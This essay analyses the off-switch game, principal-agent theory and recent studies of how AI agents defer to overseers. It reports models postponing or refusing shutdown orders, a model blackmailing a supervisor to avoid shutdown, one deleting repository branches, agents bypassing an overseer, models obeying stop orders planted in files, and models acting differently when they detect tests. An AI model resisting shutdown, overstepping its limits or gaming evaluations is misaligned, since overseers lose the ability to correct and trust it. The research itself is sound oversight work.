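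People may not react to control as the games assume, even when they share financial interests with whoever controls them. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game with a principal, an agent and an investor, in which the principal can limit how far the agent returns the investor's favour. Control had hidden costs despite the principal and the agent's shared financial interests. A machine won't necessarily resent control in this way, but it may have learned to from people.

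### When approval is slow

In most off-switch games, the human answers at once. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, studied a bureaucracy where answers could take much longer. They ran an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involving 600 public procurement officers in 26 districts. Some officers were given more authority over purchases, which their monitors had previously held. Some were offered financial incentives.

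Greater authority on its own lowered the prices officers paid by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. That figure already includes any cases where officers used their new freedom to overpay friends. Prices fell more where monitors tended to delay their approvals.

The result counts against a simple rule that an agent should always wait. The monitors were overseeing other people's money and had their own reasons for approving or delaying, and the public paid for the delay. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, recommends giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. That works for stationery, since the government can discipline an officer who overpaid. It would work much less well for an action that nobody can undo, or for an agent that could avoid the audit.

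Fear of blame can also make an overseer stop things that she should allow. Suppose the assistant asks Ines to approve moving a batch of records. The move has a 90 percent chance of going well, which is worth 10 to the clinic, and a 10 percent chance of going badly, which is worth −20. Approving it is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the clinic on average. But if the move goes badly, the owners will blame Ines, and she minds this as much as a further loss of 80. For her, approving is worth 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she says no.

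An assistant that cares only about the clinic has a reason to bypass her, because it expects going ahead to gain the clinic 7. She is perfectly rational and has all the assistant's information, so neither human error nor private information explains the failure. But blame can also encourage people to delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention a separate group of experiments in which people delegate to shift responsibility, and an overseer might likewise hand a machine the decisions she would least like to answer for.

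### Does principal-agent theory apply to AI?

The experiments all belong to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how to get one party to act for another. AI safety researchers disagree about how much they can learn from it.

Much of the argument is about *agency rents*, the gains an agent makes beyond the least it would accept for the work. Suppose a plumber would do an easy job for £100 and a hard one for £200, and the customer can't tell which kind hers is. If she offers £200 to be sure the job gets done, the plumber gets a rent of £100 whenever it is easy.

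The economist Robin Hanson used this idea to criticise Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue goals slightly different from ours and gradually gain influence over the future. Hanson took the scenario to mean that rents would grow until people were catastrophically worse off, and he thinks the economic literature is strong evidence against rents of that size. Christiano replied that he expects only ordinary rents, but worries that AI systems will save them up and eventually have more influence than people do. Principal-agent models estimate the size of the rent, but they don't cover what the agent does with it later.

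Wei Dai questioned whether there would be any rents. If several plumbers can see that the job is easy, they should bid the price down to £100. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them could be fierce. But rents disappear completely only when competition is close to perfect, and they tend to be larger for complex tasks, which people may increasingly give to AI systems.

Stuart Armstrong objected that the theory assumes somebody can enforce the contract, which might not be true of very capable AI. One response is that an AI's "contract" is its motivation, which it will want to keep, but that helps only if its designers chose the motivation well.

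I find the problem of unforeseen actions more serious.

Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Russell imagines an AI that is asked to reduce the acidity of the oceans and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Defenders of the theory reply that human employers also fail to foresee things, and that economists could model this if doing so explained much. But the modeller has to put the unforeseen action in by hand, so the model can't show whether a real AI will find one. Economists also seldom study principals who are less capable than their agents.

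The laboratory experiments have the same limits. The players were equally capable, the list of options was fixed, and a subordinate couldn't pick a card if his boss had kept that right. The experiments therefore test when people hand over decisions, but not when an agent will take a decision it wasn't given, which is the central prediction of the off-switch game.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield draw a different lesson from economics. They compare an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover everything that might happen. Law and custom help to fill the gaps in contracts between people. Someone who hires movers doesn't need a written term against knocking over a vase on the way to the van. An AI would need some way to learn these unwritten terms. Economists have also long argued that it matters who has the right to decide in the cases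 a contract leaves out. An overseer's right to stop an agent is one such right.

### More than one overseer

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which several people each delegate to their own agent. In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beachfront road. The cars score routes by speed and comfort, while the passengers have their own preferences.

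| | Second car takes the autobahn | Second car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes the autobahn | Cars 3 and 3, passengers 2 and 3 | Cars 6 and 2, passengers 3 and 3 |
| First car takes the beachfront | Cars 2 and 6, passengers 4 and 6 | Cars 0 and 0, passengers 3 and 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5. The cars could raise their own total from 6 to 8 by cooperating and taking different routes. But they would have no reason to prefer that one or the other took the beachfront, and the passengers' total could be 6 or 10 depending on which car took it.

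If each car wanted exactly what its passenger wanted, the cars could settle on the outcome worth 10. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games, agents can serve their own principals perfectly and still leave them with almost none of what they could have had together. The two agents racing for a concert ticket similarly made both owners worse off. Solving the off-switch game separately for every person and agent therefore wouldn't guarantee a good result for the group.

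The off-switch game gives the AI exactly one principal. Organisations often have several people in charge of one system, so it matters whose order the system obeys. Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid and defers completely to one engineer, who would gain 5 by cutting off a district whose residents would lose 100. By the game's standards, the AI behaves perfectly if it lets her do so, because the game counts only her payoff.

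Adding overseers protects against this, but the result depends on how the designers combine the overseers' orders. Suppose three engineers want the same thing and make mistakes independently. Each orders a shutdown 5 percent of the time when the grid is working well, and fails to order one 10 percent of the time when it is needed.

| Who can shut the system down | Needless shutdowns | Missed shutdowns |
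|---|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring two engineers is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because both read the same faulty sensor. If they want different things, the AI can't use any voting rule to learn what "the overseer" wants, and somebody has to decide how much each engineer's interests count.

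The AI may also be unsure whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Suppose carrying on is worth −20 if an order to stop is genuine, and +30 if it is fake and so carries no information. If the AI thinks the order is genuine with probability *v*, carrying on is worth 30 − 50*v*. It will therefore ignore the order whenever *v* is below 60 percent, even if it would obey any order it knew to be genuine. An AI with some other reason to continue could use doubts about the chain of command as an excuse, and a person who wants to keep it running could create such doubts.

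## Do people and AI agents defer to each other as predicted?

The off-switch game assumes that a person's decision to stop an agent depends on whether its action is good. It predicts that the agent will consult her when it is unsure and she is reliable. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 test parts of this model on real people and AI systems.

### Checking facts with an AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

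The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it gave a 70 percent chance of being true were true.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, and would have been right 73.3 percent of the time if they had simply copied the AI. But the averages hide a difference between easy and hard cases for the AI:

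| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants did better than the AI when its estimate was between about 33 and 69 percent, and worse when its estimate was closer to 0 or 100 percent. Someone who weighs evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its estimate. These participants gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own research.

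Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. In their model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance of being true.

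In the second stage, in September 2024, the researchers tried several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person who doesn't see the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| A person who sees the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI (calculated, not tested) | 73.3% |
| The AI if it is confident, otherwise a person who doesn't see the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI if it is confident, otherwise a person who sees the estimate | 74.9% |

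The last two results are statistically indistinguishable. Giving each case to whoever was better at it helped, but showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they received added almost nothing.

An agent that cared only about accuracy would divide the decisions the same way. When it is 81 percent sure, it should decide for itself, because the person is right 79 percent of the time. When it is 57 percent sure, it should leave the decision to her. An agent in the off-switch game should treat a fallible human the same way. This works here only because the AI's confidence is calibrated, which the researchers could ensure because they had the correct answers. An overseer seldom has such answers for an agent's future actions.

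The researchers also used their results to predict accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if it could search the web. The model would be right 86.4 percent of the time alone, and accuracy would be 86.7 percent if people decided the 13.9 percent of statements on which they were expected to do better. If people made every decision after seeing the model's estimate, accuracy would be 83.0 percent. That is 3.7 points below the best division of statements between people and the model, compared with a gap of 1.6 points for GPT-4o on the same statements.

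Nobody tested people with the newer model, so this assumes they would respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024. The answer key also has mistakes. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 involved wrong or ambiguous answers in the key.

### How often do coding agents ask?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with AI agents, including the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. According to Anthropic, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and the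 user can reply.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have shifted from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, reporting that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures are consistent with both accounts because they don't show whether people interrupted the turns that most needed it.

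Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The value of information predicts this pattern if the agent is less sure what the user wants on complex tasks. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so their tasks and habits may differ from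 those of Anthropic's users in general.

The developers pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Whether the agent should ask far more questions depends on how often a question would prevent a correction. Suppose a correction takes the user five minutes and answering a question takes one. If a question always prevented the correction, asking every time would save 0.46 × 5 = 2.3 minutes per turn, well over the one minute spent answering. If it prevented only one correction in three, asking would save about 0.8 minutes, and the agent would do better to carry on. Many corrections may concern details that neither side would have thought to discuss.

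The original off-switch game leaves out the time and effort it takes to ask a human, but these seem to shape how people use agents. For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures are rough because Claude estimated them from individual actions.

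Approval may also carry little information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and they may have stopped paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they have, because a careful user would also accept 93 percent of requests if 93 percent were harmless. A user who approved 93 percent at random would stop only 7 percent of the harmful actions, along with 7 percent of the harmless ones, so an agent in the off-switch game would have no reason to wait for that user's approval, as it would for a careful user's.

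On several subscription plans, automatic screening has now replaced these prompts by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. For most actions, software therefore decides in the overseer's place, and it may misjudge what she would have allowed.

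### Do models stop when told to?

An agent chooses when to ask a question, but a stop order can arrive at any time. *ShutdownMod*, a 2026 paper by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Elliott Thornley, tested how seven language models respond to one. The researchers took records of agents doing software tasks, cut each one off partway through, and inserted an order to stop. They then asked a model to respond as if it had been doing the task itself.

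When told to stop, the model could comply, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the order came from a trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests with six versions of the order, including a plain "Stop now, please", a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

A model counted as failing to comply if it postponed, refused or carried on working. This happened in 0.8 percent of tests on bug fixes, 3.6 percent of those on command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent of those on SWE-chat sessions.

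Before adding the signature check, the researchers had run a smaller set of tests in which the model had no way to verify the order. They had also planted orders in files and query results that the model read as part of its task. Since anyone might have written these, the model was supposed to ignore them. The results for command-line tasks were:

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Obeyed a planted order |
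|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The off-switch game assumes that the agent knows whose orders to follow. An agent that doesn't know may do better to ignore an order to stop that is probably fake, and Anthropic's Fable 5 fits this pattern. It almost always complied when it could check the order's signature, ignored nearly a quarter of orders when it couldn't, and obeyed only one planted order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped in all three situations, so an outsider could easily halt its work.

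The signature check probably explains much of the improvement between the first two columns, but the added instructions also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could verify the order. These details may have made the model take the order more seriously.

In the SWE-chat tests, about 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the order was genuine, so doubt about who sent the order doesn't explain every failure. Some models wrote that the task came first. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. In another case, it treated the budget warning as a reason to work faster.

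Some of these responses are hard to call resistance. A developer might be glad that the agent submitted a finished fix, just as Ines would rather not have her clinic's records split between two servers. In 18.5 percent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for a delay but still chose the option to postpone, perhaps because it misunderstood the options.

Models complied most often when the order said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work. An agent that weighs the value of finishing against the order would behave this way, because finishing a cancelled task that nobody will use is worth nothing. But an agent could also behave this way because it learned in training that people normally stop working on cancelled tasks.

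### What can shutdown tests tell us?

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts this is strong evidence that future models will resist when they are about to cause a catastrophe. Writing in June 2026, before *ShutdownMod* appeared, he pointed out that the most comprehensive study at the time used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers told models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

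Biyani and colleagues answer part of this criticism, since they used many tasks and found some non-compliance even after a model had verified a clear order. But their tasks were also harmless, and they studied only goals the model received as part of its task. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

Their method also can't detect an agent that prevents the shutdown order from arriving. An agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would get a perfect score, although it would violate one of the original requirements for corrigibility. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, a Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

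A model may also behave better if it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 95 percent for bug fixes and 98 percent for command-line tasks, but 79 percent for SWE-chat sessions. The same judges gave transcripts of real use an average of 81 percent, so they couldn't easily tell the SWE-chat tests from ordinary work. This matters for the argument that disguised tests can deter misbehavior, though the tested models might notice clues that the judges missed.

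### Written rules on whom to heed

An agent in the off-switch game decides whether to defer by calculating expected values, whereas developers mostly train language models to defer. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Claude's extra questions on complex tasks are therefore weak evidence that uncertain agents will choose to ask without being trained to, because Claude may only be doing what its training rewarded.

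AI companies also write down the behavior they want from their models. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Text in files, web pages and tool results has no authority by default, so a model that followed the document would ignore the planted stop orders. Under the spec, the model should consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording, and it shouldn't adopt self-preservation as a goal of its own.

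Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Under it, Claude should guess what a business would want in cases its instructions don't cover. For example, if a customer-service assistant for a software product gets a general programming question, it should usually help, since the business would probably approve. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can object but should respect the user's choice.

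The first of these rules resembles policy alignment, because it requires Claude to act as an absent principal would want. The second gives weight to people's right to decide. The off-switch game leaves out this right, but people in experiments have paid to keep it.

The constitution's approach to shutdown differs from the off-switch game. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate efforts to stop or correct it. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even if Claude is confident in its own judgement. If the training worked perfectly, the commitment would therefore avoid the problem of fully updated deference.

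But a written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic has recorded cases in which its models took initiative that users hadn't intended. In one, a model misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository.

Trained deference may also fail in unfamiliar situations, as Christiano acknowledged for agents that learn to be corrigible. Using the same set of stop orders for both kinds of task, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen's non-compliance rate was 0.9 percent on bug fixes but 11.7 percent on command-line tasks. The two kinds of test delivered and scored the orders differently, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

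A better test of whether a model calculates when to defer would keep the operator's order the same and change what the model is told about the operator. Suppose it is told that the operator stops 20 percent of good actions and every bad one. A model that calculates when to defer should comply more often as the harm from a bad action grows, and less often as the value of a good one grows. A model with a trained habit of stopping might comply equally often in every case. Such a model would fit the off-switch game poorly, but it might be safer to use when its estimates of harm are wrong.
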